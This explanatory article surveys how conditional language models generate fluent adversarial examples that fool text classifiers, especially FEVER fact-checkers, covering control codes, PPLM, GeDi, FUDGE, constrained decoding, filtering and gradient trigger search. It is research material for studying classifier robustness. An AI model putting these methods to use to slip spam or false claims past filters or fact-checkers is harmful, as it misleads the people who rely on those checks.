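# Generating fluent adversarial examples with conditional language models

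## What is a generated adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that makes a classifier give a wrong answer where a careful person would give the right one. A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Researchers build adversarial examples to find where classifiers fail and to train better ones. People can also use them to get spam past a filter or a false claim past an automated fact-checker.

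A generated adversarial example is a new sentence that a language model writes to fool a text classifier. The language model is called the generator, and the classifier is called the attacked classifier. The generator is conditioned on the label the sentence should have or on words it must contain. Most other attacks on text classifiers start with a sentence that the classifier gets right and swap words or letters until its prediction changes.

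### Editing an existing text

The idea comes from image recognition, where a change to the pixels can be too small to see and still alter the classifier's answer. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey, gives the usual formula. For a classifier $f$ and an original input $x$, the attacker looks for the nearest input $x'$ that receives a different label:

$$\min_{x'} \|x - x'\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) = l,\; f(x') = l',\; l \neq l'$$

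The distance $\|x - x'\|$ between two images is easy to compute from their pixels. There is no equally obvious distance between two sentences, and a reader can see every changed word, as *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) points out. Researchers working on text therefore replaced the requirement that a change be too small to see with the requirement that it preserve meaning. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), which attacks large language models used as classifiers, still counts an edited sentence as adversarial if it keeps its meaning and the model misclassifies it.

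*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sets out four constraints that an edit may have to respect, and illustrates them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the constraint on meaning, and "Shall I compares thee" breaks the constraint on grammar. The overlap constraint limits how many characters an edit can change. The non-suspicion constraint rules out "Am I gonna compare thee", which is grammatical but which Shakespeare would not have written. In the paper's example of a successful attack, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" changed a sentiment classifier's prediction from negative to positive.

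Editing an existing sentence is convenient because a person has already checked the original's label, and that label should carry over if the edit keeps the meaning. Morris and colleagues imagine an unusual exception, a classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" then keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. For sentiment or fact-checking, the label usually does carry over.

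Attackers have often relied too heavily on that reference point. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) warned that an edit which changes the correct output defeats the purpose of the attack, and found that few of the attacks it reviewed had taken this into account. Morris and colleagues then asked people whether the edits of two leading word-substitution attacks preserved meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. One TextFooler edit changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which is no longer praise. When the researchers tightened TextFooler's limits to match human judgement, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%, so much of its original success had come from edits that people would not accept.

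Anyone who doubts an edit can compare the edited sentence with the original. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), people and language models reworded statements to mislead a classifier. The study used such a comparison to discard 70 of 293 human rewrites (24%) and none of the models'.

### Writing a new text

A text written from scratch has no original beside it. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, made the difference exact for images. Let $o(x)$ be the label that people would give $x$, let $\mathcal{O}$ be the set of images that look realistic to people, and let $\mathcal{T}$ be a set of labelled test images. The edited examples are then

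$$\mathcal{A}_p = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid \exists x' \in \mathcal{T},\; \|x - x'\| \leq \epsilon \,\wedge\, f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \neq f(x)\}$$

and the unrestricted ones, which include those written from scratch, are

$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid o(x) \neq f(x)\}$$

Every member of $\mathcal{A}_p$ also belongs to $\mathcal{A}_u$. The second definition omits the labelled neighbour $x'$, which gave the attacker his reason for believing that he knows $o(x)$. Without it, he has only the intended label, which is the one he asked the generator for. This is not guaranteed to match the true label, which is the one that careful human readers give the result.

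Song and colleagues had to pay crowd workers to check whether their images showed the intended digits. They generated 1,000 images of each handwritten digit, all constructed so that the attacked classifier misread them, and five workers labeled each image. The headline success rate of 88.8%, against a classifier with a mathematical guarantee against small edits, therefore measures how often the workers agreed with the intended digit. For the digit 1, the rate was only 57.3%.

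Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, brought the approach to film reviews. Their generator is a variational autoencoder, a network that turns random numbers and a chosen class into a sentence. During training it earns credit when the attacked classifier assigns its review to the wrong class. A second set of networks, one per class, learns to tell generated reviews from real reviews of that class, and so pushes the generator to write reviews that belong where they should. The researchers trained the system with and without this second set on the Rotten Tomatoes data:

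| Training | Attack success | Valid on human reading |
|---|---|---|
| With the per-class networks | 90.2% | 75% |
| Without them | 94.1% | 15% |

The success rates barely differ, and the worse generator has the slightly higher one. Ren and colleagues explain that the easiest way to make a classifier label a supposedly positive review negative is to add a word like "bad", which makes the review actually negative. They judged validity by hand on only 100 texts per setting, but a sixty-point gap in validity is far too large to be sampling error.

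Ren and colleagues argue for generating adversarial texts rather than editing existing ones because a generator can supply more of them. An attacker who edits must first collect correctly labelled texts of the right class, and the size of that collection limits the number of attacks. A trained generator has no such limit, and theirs took 0.014 seconds per text, against 0.05 for a well-known editing attack. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, took an approach between the two. They searched a generative model's internal representation of the data for natural-looking inputs that change the classifier's answer. The generator produces the new input, but the search starts from a real example.

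### Left-to-right language models

Later attacks mostly replaced these special-purpose networks with general language models that write from left to right. Such a model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every possible next token given the tokens so far. The chain rule of probability turns those single steps into a probability for a whole text $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$:

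$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

If the model gives "The" a probability of 0.05 as the first word, "bridge" 0.002 after "The", and "opened" 0.01 after "The bridge", the probability of the three-word text is 0.05 × 0.002 × 0.01, or one in a million. Generating text follows the same steps. The program picks a token from the model's distribution, either the most probable one or one drawn at random, appends it and computes the next distribution. Niewiński, Pszona and Janicka (2019), who built one of the early attacks of this kind, remark in *TMLab* that simply continuing a given context leaves the user with very little control over the output.

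A conditional language model adds a condition $c$ to every step:

$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid c, x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

The condition can be a label, a passage of evidence, a list of required words, or a control code, which is a token placed before a text to set its domain, style or label. Training on texts that fit their conditions makes the generator more likely to write fitting texts, but it will still sometimes write an unsupported claim when asked for a supported one. A generator's label fidelity is the share of its texts whose true label matches the intended label.

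GPT-2 is a left-to-right language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Its largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI held that version back until November 2019, when ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019) reported its release.

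### Fact-checking as the test case

Many of the GPT-2 attacks aim at fact-checkers, and most of those use FEVER, a dataset that Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, built from Wikipedia. It holds 185,445 short claims, each with one of three labels. Take an invented evidence sentence:

*The Halden Bridge opened in 1931 and carries two lanes of road traffic across the River Arne.*

The claim "Cars can cross the River Arne on the Halden Bridge" gets the label SUPPORTS. "The Halden Bridge opened in 1950" would get REFUTES, and "The Halden Bridge has a steel frame" would get NOT ENOUGH INFO, because the sentence has no information about the bridge's material.

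The border between REFUTES and NOT ENOUGH INFO is not always clear. Thorne and colleagues discuss the claim "Shakira is Canadian" alongside a sentence that calls her a Colombian singer. Many readers would choose REFUTES, but the guidelines preferred NOT ENOUGH INFO because people can hold two citizenships and annotators were to set aside their own knowledge of the world. In a sample of about 7,500 claims, each labelled by five people, agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So there is some doubt about even the true label of a claim, and a generated claim near that border may pass or fail depending on who reads it.

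The last step of fact-checking is a case of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. The evidence is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) report in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* that the winning team in the first FEVER competition built its final stage this way. A full fact-checker must first find the evidence in Wikipedia, and an attack can make that search fail. When an experiment gives the classifier the correct evidence, any mistake must come from the inference.

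The label applies to the claim and evidence as a pair, so a small error in the claim can change the label. *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (2019) notes that even an edited pair may need a new label, for example when the edit turns entailment into neutrality. A generated claim must be faithful, meaning that it has the intended relation to its evidence. Some benchmarks would miss some of these errors. *TRUE* (2022), for example, treats supported claims as consistent with the evidence and all others as inconsistent, so a claim could drift from REFUTES to NOT ENOUGH INFO and still be labelled inconsistent.

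### Scores and attacker access

Papers on these attacks usually report the classifier's performance as macro F1. For a single label, precision ($P$) is the share of the classifier's uses of that label that are correct, and recall ($R$) is the share of the items with that true label that the classifier finds. F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$, and macro F1 is the plain average over the labels, so neglecting one label lowers the score. On a balanced FEVER test set, answering NOT ENOUGH INFO every time gives 33% accuracy but a macro F1 of 0.17, because the other two labels score zero. *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims* (Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein, 2020) uses generated claims to attack a fact-checking classifier that had a macro F1 of 0.866 on ordinary FEVER claims.

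Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text, and often stands in for poor fluency:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 12 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. The value depends on the scoring model, and papers also use different formulas, so perplexities from different papers are rarely comparable. Ren and colleagues omit the exponential from their formula, so their scores of 2.79 with the per-class networks and 7.32 without them are logarithms. If they used natural logarithms, the perplexities were about 16 and 1,500.

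Low perplexity is weak evidence of good writing. A universal trigger is a word that pushes the classifier towards a chosen wrong label on many inputs. When Atanasova and colleagues put one in front of existing claims, average perplexity rose only from 11.92 to 12.96, though they call the results nonsensical.

What an attacker can do also depends on access. With white-box access, he knows the classifier's parameters and can calculate how each word affects its output. With black-box access, he can only submit texts and see the output, which may include a confidence score or, in the hard-label setting of *LBA* (2026), only the label. Ren and colleagues need white-box access to the classifier to train their generator, but no access to generate text with it. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025), a survey, found that most attacks made through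 the claim assume black-box access.

### Three demands on a generated example

A generated adversarial example must read as normal text, fit its intended label, and be misclassified by the attacked classifier. Liu and colleagues ask for the same combination because they think the classifier's failures should expose faulty reasoning rather than mere sensitivity to noise.

The Halden Bridge example can show how an attempt goes wrong. Suppose the intended label is SUPPORTS, the target label (the wrong answer the attacker wants) is REFUTES, and the classifier has learned to associate "not" with REFUTES. This weakness is plausible because Liu and colleagues describe a defence that weakens the link between phrases such as "did not" and particular labels in FEVER. The claims and the classifier's answers in this example are invented.

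| Generated claim | Normal text? | True label | Classifier's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Halden Bridge had not yet opened in 1930. | Yes | SUPPORTS | REFUTES | Meets all three demands |
| Halden Bridge in 1930 it have not yet opened the. | No | SUPPORTS | REFUTES | Fails as text |
| The Halden Bridge had not yet opened in 1940. | Yes | REFUTES | REFUTES | Fails on the label |
| The Halden Bridge opened in 1931. | Yes | SUPPORTS | SUPPORTS | Fails to fool the classifier |

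The 1940 claim is easy to mistake for a successful adversarial example. It differs from the successful claim by one digit and reads just as well, and a program that compares the classifier's answer with the intended label counts both as successes. But the classifier labels the 1940 claim correctly. A person who checks the evidence will see the difference at once, while the two claims will have almost the same perplexity.

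Having three labels adds a further complication. If the generator had written "The Halden Bridge had not yet needed repairs in 1940", the true label would be NOT ENOUGH INFO. A classifier that answered REFUTES would be wrong, so the claim would count as an adversarial example under Song and colleagues' definition, even though it did not have the label the generator was asked for.

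## How is a language model conditioned on a label or a required word?

A language model can learn to follow a label or include a required word during training, or a program can impose the condition while an ordinary model generates text. Training requires suitable text and computing time before generation can begin. Imposing the condition later leaves the model unchanged, but it slows generation and can make the text less fluent. Required words add a difficulty because each must appear at some particular point in the text, whereas a label describes the whole text.

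### Control codes

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, built the condition into the training text. The researchers, who worked at Salesforce, collected 140 GB of text from sources such as Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg, Amazon reviews, news sites and 45 Reddit forums. They cut it into sequences and put a control code in front of each one to name its source. Then they trained a language model with 1.63 billion parameters, also called CTRL, to predict each token from the code and the tokens before it. Training lowers the loss

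$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k} \sum_{i} \log p(x_i^k \mid c^k, x_1^k, \ldots, x_{i-1}^k)$$

where $x^k$ is the $k$-th training sequence and $c^k$ is its code. This is ordinary language-model training with one extra token at the front.

To generate a text, the user supplies a code and, optionally, the first few words. Given the opening "A knife", the code for horror stories produced a text with a scream and a spider, and the code for reviews produced one by a satisfied customer whose husband cuts his own meat. The user can also add a rating after the reviews code, which conditions the model on a label because the rating sets the sentiment of the text. A rating of 5.0 produced praise for a hair product, and a rating of 1.0 produced a complaint about a flimsy case.

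Training CTRL took about two weeks on 256 cores of Google's TPU chips, and its codes are fixed once training ends. Zandie and Mahoor (2021), in *Topical Language Generation using Transformers*, object that anyone who wants a new topic must retrain the model on data that carries a new code. Fact-checking would also require retraining, because CTRL's training data did not include FEVER and so it has no code for SUPPORTS or REFUTES.

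Keskar and colleagues also changed how the program picks each token. If it draws at random from the model's distribution, it will sometimes draw a wrong answer. Asked for the capital of Australia, the model gives Canberra the highest probability but leaves some for Melbourne and Sydney. If the program always takes the most probable token instead, the text tends to repeat itself. Their solution, penalised sampling, stays close to the most probable token but lowers the score of any token that the text already contains:

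$$p_i = \frac{\exp\left(s_i / (T \cdot I_i)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(s_j / (T \cdot I_j)\right)}$$

Here $s_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the choice on the top tokens. The penalty $I_i$ is 1 for a new token and about 1.2 for one already generated. Suppose "bridge" scores 6.0 and "road" scores 5.5. The program picks "bridge" the first time, but then the score for "bridge" drops to 6.0 / 1.2 = 5.0, so the program picks "road" next.

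When a score is negative, the formula makes a repeated token more likely instead of less, because dividing −6 by 1.2 gives −5. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) uses the same penalty but first shifts all the scores so that the highest is 10. Near-greedy decoding matters more for an attacker than for a storyteller, because one randomly drawn year can turn a supported claim into a refuted one.

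A model trained with control codes can also work backwards from a text to its probable code, using Bayes' rule:

$$p(c \mid x) \propto p(x \mid c)\, p(c)$$

Keskar and colleagues guessed which part of the training data a sentence most resembles by comparing its probability under different codes. If a text has probability 4 × 10⁻⁹ under one code and 1 × 10⁻⁹ under another, and the two codes are equally likely beforehand, the first code gets a probability of 0.8. They gave every code the same prior probability because the true shares favoured the largest sources too heavily. Small changes to a sentence could change the guess. The top source for "Global warming is a lie." was a Reddit forum for unpopular opinions, but without the full stop it was a forum for simple explanations. The researchers warn that the ranking doesn't measure whether a statement is true.

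### Fine-tuning on a fixed format

An attacker does not need to train a model from nothing. Fine-tuning means continuing the training of an existing model on a smaller collection of texts, and if every text in that collection has the same layout, the model learns to continue the layout. For fact-checking, a training line might hold a required word, the evidence and a claim, with a separator between them:

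*before | The Halden Bridge opened in 1931 and carries two lanes of road traffic across the River Arne. | The Halden Bridge opened before 1940.*

After training, the attacker supplies the first two fields and the model generates the third. This prefix serves as the condition $c$, and neither the model's architecture nor its loss has to change. The required word needs no manual annotation because a program can copy it from the claim. The label can be another field, or the attacker can train a separate model on the claims of each label, as Atanasova and colleagues did with GPT-2 in their attack on a FEVER classifier. They cite CTRL as a precedent for conditional generation but did not run it.

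CTRL can also be fine-tuned this way. Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *Aspect-Controlled Neural Argument Generation*, used it to write one-sentence arguments rather than attacks. Their control code consists of a topic, a stance and an aspect, which is the consideration the argument focuses on. For example, "Nuclear Energy CON cancer" is the code for an argument against nuclear energy that deals with cancer. Fine-tuning on 1.6 million sentences took about five days on a single graphics card.

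The aspect is close to a required word, and Schiller and colleagues counted how often it appeared in the output, allowing synonyms and inflected forms. It appeared in 79% of the arguments from a model trained on Reddit comments and in 74% from one trained on general web pages. When given the same codes, a comparison model trained on arguments not grouped by aspect included it in only 8%. Training on grouped arguments therefore accounts for most of the success, but it doesn't guarantee that the requested word will appear.

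Their figures for stance are harder to interpret. The generated arguments had the requested stance with an F1 of 0.78 to 0.83, depending on the stance and the training data, and about 15% were not arguments at all. However, the researchers evaluated the output with the same automatic classifier they had used to label the training sentences. If the classifier mislabels a certain kind of sentence as supportive, the generator learns to write such sentences when a supportive argument is requested, and the classifier then marks them correct. The figures therefore show how well the output matches the classifier's labels, which is a weaker test than having a careful reader check the stance.

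Fine-tuning teaches the model the subject and style of its training texts along with the condition. Krause and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on film reviews with codes for positive and negative, then gave it the openings of book chapters to continue. Human raters thought between 55% and 65% of the continuations were film reviews. CTRL had learned sentiment from Amazon reviews, and raters thought about 30% of its continuations looked like Amazon reviews. CTRL's sentiment codes had no visible effect on the book continuations, which scored 2.86 out of 5 for positivity with the positive code and 2.90 with the negative code.

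This limitation matters less to an attacker who fine-tunes on FEVER, because the attacker wants text that looks like a FEVER claim. It becomes a problem when the attacker targets a classifier that reads another kind of text.

### Steering with a classifier

Bayes' rule suggests a way to condition a language model without training it. An ordinary model supplies $p(x)$, a classifier supplies $p(c \mid x)$, and their product gives the conditional distribution:

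$$p(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\, p(c \mid x)^w$$

With $w = 1$, the formula is Bayes' rule. A larger $w$ increases the classifier's influence, and $w = 0$ removes it. In practice, a program applies the formula one token at a time.

Suppose the intended label is REFUTES and the generator has written "The Halden Bridge carries". An ordinary language model offers three next words. A classifier estimates, for each one, how likely the finished claim is to be refuted by the evidence. The numbers are invented:

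| Next word | Fluency probability | Classifier score | Result at $w = 1$ | Result at $w = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| four | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| no | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.59 |

For "two" at $w = 1$, the product is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The other two products are both 0.18, so the total is 0.41 and the probability of "two" is 0.05 / 0.41 = 0.12. Squaring the classifier scores for $w = 2$ gives products of 0.005, 0.108 and 0.162. The probability of "two", which the language model rated most likely, falls to 0.005 / 0.275 = 0.02, and the word it rated least likely now has the highest probability.

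Stronger control therefore makes the text less fluent, and it may also weaken an attack. Strong control favors the word "no" because it is such an obvious sign of a refuted claim, and a fact-checking classifier will probably treat it as one. The resulting claims can have the right label but be too easy to classify correctly to fool the classifier.

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, aimed at the same product by a less direct route. Their method, PPLM, changes the model's internal record of the text so far, which GPT-2 consults when it predicts the next token. At each token, the program does the following:

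1. It runs the language model and has a small attribute classifier score the result for the desired topic or sentiment.
2. It calculates the gradient of that score, which gives the direction in which to change the stored numbers so that the score rises.
3. It moves the stored numbers a short way in that direction, and repeats this between 3 and 10 times.
4. It runs the language model again with the changed numbers and draws the next token.

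If $H$ is the stored record and $\Delta H$ the change to it, each small move is

$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \alpha \frac{\nabla_{\Delta H} \log p(c \mid H + \Delta H)}{\left\| \nabla_{\Delta H} \log p(c \mid H + \Delta H) \right\|^{\gamma}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the formula evens out large and small gradients. The language model's parameters stay the same. The attribute classifier can be as simple as a list of topic words, or a single layer with about a thousand parameters per attribute.

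Unconstrained, these updates would soon produce nonsense that the attribute classifier scores highly. Dathathri and colleagues recognise this as an adversarial attack on their own classifier, and guard against it by penalising changes that move the model's predictions far from the original ones and by drawing each token from a blend of the changed and original distributions. An attacker who steers a generator towards a label runs the same risk, because the text may fool the steering classifier without actually having the intended label.

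Dathathri and colleagues had human annotators compare PPLM, applied to a 345-million-parameter GPT-2, with the much larger CTRL. Three annotators judged each pair, rating fluency from 1 to 5.

| Measure | PPLM | CTRL |
|---|---|---|
| Texts on the requested topic | 56.0% | 50.0% |
| Fluency in the topic test | 3.61 | 3.63 |
| Texts with the requested sentiment | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| Fluency in the sentiment test | 3.36 | 3.54 |

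PPLM did slightly better on topic, and CTRL did slightly better on sentiment, where its texts were also more fluent. The sentiment test had at most 90 texts per system, so the gap there comes to six texts or fewer. PPLM also benefited from selection, because the program wrote several texts for each opening and kept the one with the best classifier score. In a separate test without that selection, its sentiment accuracy fell from 73.7% to 39.6% and its fluency from 3.29 to 2.79. Unsteered GPT-2 had a fluency of 3.54 in that test, so the gradient updates alone made the writing considerably less fluent.

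The sentiment test also shows that automatic labels can differ substantially from human ones. CTRL's accuracy was 96.6% when measured with a separate sentiment classifier, twenty points higher than when measured with human labels.

PPLM is slow because it takes repeated gradient steps. Krause and colleagues timed it on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 at 3.116 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 for the same model without steering. At those speeds, a twenty-token claim would take about a minute instead of just over a second. Computing the gradients also requires the language model's weights, which companies that sell access to a model over the internet usually do not share.

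Reweighting the next-token probabilities directly, as in the Halden Bridge table, requires only the model's output. However, a normal classifier would have to read the text once with each candidate token attached, and a vocabulary has 20,000 tokens or more.

GeDi, the method of Krause and colleagues, gets round this by using a small conditional language model as the classifier. It runs that model twice at each step, once with the desired control code $c$ and once with an opposite code $\bar{c}$. Each run gives the probability of every possible next token at once. Bayes' rule then turns the two sets of probabilities into a class score for each candidate. With equal priors, the score is

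$$p(c \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{p(x_{1:t} \mid c)}{p(x_{1:t} \mid c) + p(x_{1:t} \mid \bar{c})}$$

This is CTRL's method for guessing the source of a text, applied to unfinished sentences. The comparison cancels whatever the two codes have in common. For example, suppose a guide model trained on film reviews assigns the text so far the same probability under the positive and negative codes. If "cinematic" has a probability of 0.02 under both codes, its score is 0.5 and it gets no advantage. If "wonderful" has a probability of 0.03 under the positive code and 0.01 under the negative one, its score is 0.75. In practice, Krause and colleagues also adjust for the length of the text.

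GeDi worked much better on the book chapters, where direct conditioning had failed. With a guide model trained on film reviews, it steered the large GPT-2 to positivity scores of 3.65 for positive texts and 1.98 for negative ones, compared with 3.53 and 2.62 for PPLM. Raters found both kinds of GeDi text about as book-like as text from unsteered GPT-2. Generation took 0.095 seconds per token, about 1.5 times as long as with GPT-2 alone. The attacker has to train the guide model, but training a small one takes less than a day on one graphics card. The three FEVER labels would require three runs per step instead of two.

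Zandie and Mahoor use a score that takes even less computation. A topic model, a statistical summary of which words occur together in documents, gives each token a fixed probability of belonging to a topic, and the program adds the logarithm of that probability to the token's score. A strength setting works like $w$. The program does not adjust the scores of implausible tokens, those that the language model scores below a threshold, because raising them harmed fluency.

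This method assumes that a token's topic does not depend on the words before it. The assumption is reasonable for topics, since "parliament" suggests politics almost anywhere, but it fails for labels that depend on evidence. If the Halden Bridge opened in 1931, the token "1931" makes the claim true after "The Halden Bridge opened in" but false after "The Halden Bridge opened two years before". A classifier that steers a generator towards SUPPORTS or REFUTES therefore needs the evidence and the whole claim so far as input.

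All these comparisons date from 2019 to 2021 and used models no larger than CTRL. They show how the methods rank on such models, but they are little evidence of how well a current model follows a condition.

### Required words in the middle of a sentence

Suppose the generator must use the word "already" in a claim about the Halden Bridge. A left-to-right model can easily generate the words after "already", because it computes $p(\text{rest} \mid \text{words so far})$ directly. The words before it are harder, because the model must generate them before "already" appears, and it has no direct formula for the probability of an opening given a later word.

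Bayes' rule does give an indirect one. If $a$ is the opening and $v$ the required word that comes straight after it, then

$$p(a \mid v) = \frac{p(a)\, p(v \mid a)}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\, p(v \mid a')}$$

Both terms in the numerator are easy to compute, but the denominator is a sum over every possible opening. With a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens, there are 3.2 × 10²¹ openings of five tokens. The word's position is usually not fixed, so the sum must also include openings of every other length.

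A program that looks only one token ahead can miss a better place for the required word. Suppose that word is "already" and the text so far is "The Halden Bridge". The probability that "already" comes next is 0.002. The probability of "had" is 0.1, and the probability of "already" after "had" is 0.04, so "had already" has a probability of 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004, twice that of inserting "already" immediately. "The Halden Bridge had already opened" is also a more natural sentence. But with only one token of lookahead, the program has no basis for choosing "had" over "opened" or "carries".

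Fine-tuning on a fixed format avoids the problem by putting a copy of the required word in front of the text. The model then has "already" in its input from the start, so it can generate words that lead up to it. It learns to do this from examples, so the word is not guaranteed to appear.

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, instead trained a small classifier to look ahead. It reads an unfinished text and a word, and estimates the probability that the word will appear later. The training data need no human labels. Yang and Klein had GPT-2 write 10 million texts, cut them off at various points, and recorded which words came afterwards. During generation, the program multiplies the classifier's estimate by GPT-2's probability for each of the 200 likeliest next tokens:

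$$p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}, c) \propto p(c \mid x_{1:i})\, p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})$$

This is the reweighting formula with $w = 1$, and $c$ now means "the word will appear in the rest of the text". In the Halden Bridge example, "had" would get a high estimate because "already" often follows it. Krause and colleagues set $w$ above 1 for stronger control. Yang and Klein keep it at 1 because the formula follows from Bayes' rule only at that value.

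FUDGE's most telling test was on poetry. It was given the first line of the closing couplet of each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had to write a second line that kept the metre, rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. Rhyming is a strict version of the required-word problem, because the word must fall on the tenth syllable. After a line ending in "fear", FUDGE could have written "clear" after seven syllables, but it wrote "pretty" first so that "clear" came in the right place. It met all the conditions for 44% of the lines, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and none for PPLM. Its lines were less fluent than those of unsteered GPT-2, with an average perplexity of 71 instead of 44.

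Yang and Klein also ran a test with lists of topic words, in which human raters compared FUDGE with each of three other methods:

| Other method | On topic: other method | On topic: FUDGE | Fluency: other method | Fluency: FUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bonus for listed words | 49% | 75% | 2.50 | 4.21 |
| PPLM | 45% | 74% | 4.05 | 4.16 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned with a word in front | 24% | 76% | 3.95 | 4.22 |

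The fixed bonus raises the score of every listed word at every step, so the text often repeated the list and was rated low for fluency. The poor result for fine-tuning is weak evidence against the prefix format, because the test did not suit that format. Yang and Klein trained the model on one word at a time, then averaged its predictions over a whole list, which they call an ad hoc solution. They also trained it on GPT-2's own output, and suspect that this made it repetitive. In addition, the raters judged whether a text was on topic, and nobody counted how often a particular required word appeared, which is what an attacker would want to know.

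Lexically constrained decoding ensures that the required word appears. Some rules are easy to enforce because the program can detect immediately when a token breaks them. Yang and Klein cite Hafez, a poetry generator that never picks a word that breaks the metre. A required word is harder to enforce because an unfinished text that lacks the word could still include it later. The program therefore has to insert the word at some point and compare the results.

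The usual way to include a required word is to keep several unfinished texts at once. At each step, the program extends every text with its likeliest next tokens and also tries the required word. It ranks the texts that already contain the word separately from those that don't, because the forced word would otherwise put them at the bottom of the ranking. It accepts a text as finished only if it contains the word. For "already", the program would try "The Halden already", "The Halden Bridge already" and "The Halden Bridge had already", and would probably rank the third highest. The search therefore compares a few good openings instead of summing over all of them, which would be impossible.

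The method requires extra computing for each unfinished text, and it produces an awkward sentence when the required word fits none of them. It also does not control the label. "The Halden Bridge had already opened in 1940" and "The Halden Bridge had already opened in 1920" both contain the required word, but only the first is true.

### Sampling and discarding

The simplest method is to sample many texts from the unmodified model and discard those that fail a check, for example because the required word is missing or a classifier assigns the wrong label. If the check is accurate, the remaining texts follow the model's own distribution over texts that meet the condition. The required word can appear anywhere in the sentence.

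If a share $q$ of texts passes, the program has to generate $1/q$ texts on average for each one it keeps. Suppose the required word appears in 2% of texts and the label is right in 60%. If the two are independent, about one text in 83 passes. If fine-tuning raises the share of texts containing the word to 75%, about one in two passes. This is a good reason to combine fine-tuning with filtering, as Atanasova and colleagues did. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to use the trigger words, then kept only claims that contained one and passed a check on the label.

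Dathathri and colleagues tested selection without steering. They generated several texts with GPT-2 for each opening and kept the one that the attribute classifier scored highest. This raised the share of texts with the requested sentiment from 19.3% to 41.5%, about as much as gradient steering alone did, without reducing fluency. For topics, the share rose only from 11.1% to 15.8%. Selection can only choose among texts that GPT-2 has already generated, and GPT-2 often generates positive or negative text by chance but seldom generates text on a given topic.

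A program can check for a required word without error, but a label checker makes mistakes. Suppose 60% of the generated claims have the intended label, and the checker passes 90% of those and 30% of the rest. Out of 100 claims, it passes 54 with the right label and 12 with the wrong one, so 18% of the claims that pass are mislabeled. Generating more claims gives the attacker more that pass, but the mislabeled share stays the same.

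Real checkers can do worse than that. Atanasova and colleagues checked the labels of their claims with a natural language inference model trained on a different dataset from FEVER, then annotated 312 of the resulting claims by hand. Comparing these annotations with the intended labels gave a macro F1 of only 0.589, so the check had let through many claims that did not have the intended label.

A checker can also discard the best claims, such as the earlier "The Halden Bridge had not yet opened in 1930". If the checker shares the attacked classifier's association of "not" with REFUTES, it will label this SUPPORTS claim REFUTES and discard it. A classifier with the same weakness also causes problems when it steers the generator, because it will push the text away from "not" whenever the intended label is SUPPORTS. An attacker therefore needs a checker that does not share the attacked classifier's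 mistakes, but models trained on similar data often share them.

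## Where do trigger words come from, and why do they change the true label?

A universal trigger comes from an automatic search through a classifier's vocabulary for the words that push it furthest towards the target label, regardless of how they change the sentence's meaning. In inference and fact-checking, the most effective words are often negations. Putting a negation in front of a true claim can make the claim false, in which case the classifier's new label is correct.

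### Searching with the gradient

Finding a single trigger word by testing 20,000 words in front of each of 1,000 claims would take 20 million runs of the classifier. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), designed for swapping characters, estimates the effect of every possible swap on a text from one forward and one backward pass through the classifier. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's label for a news story about Soweto from World to Sci/Tech.

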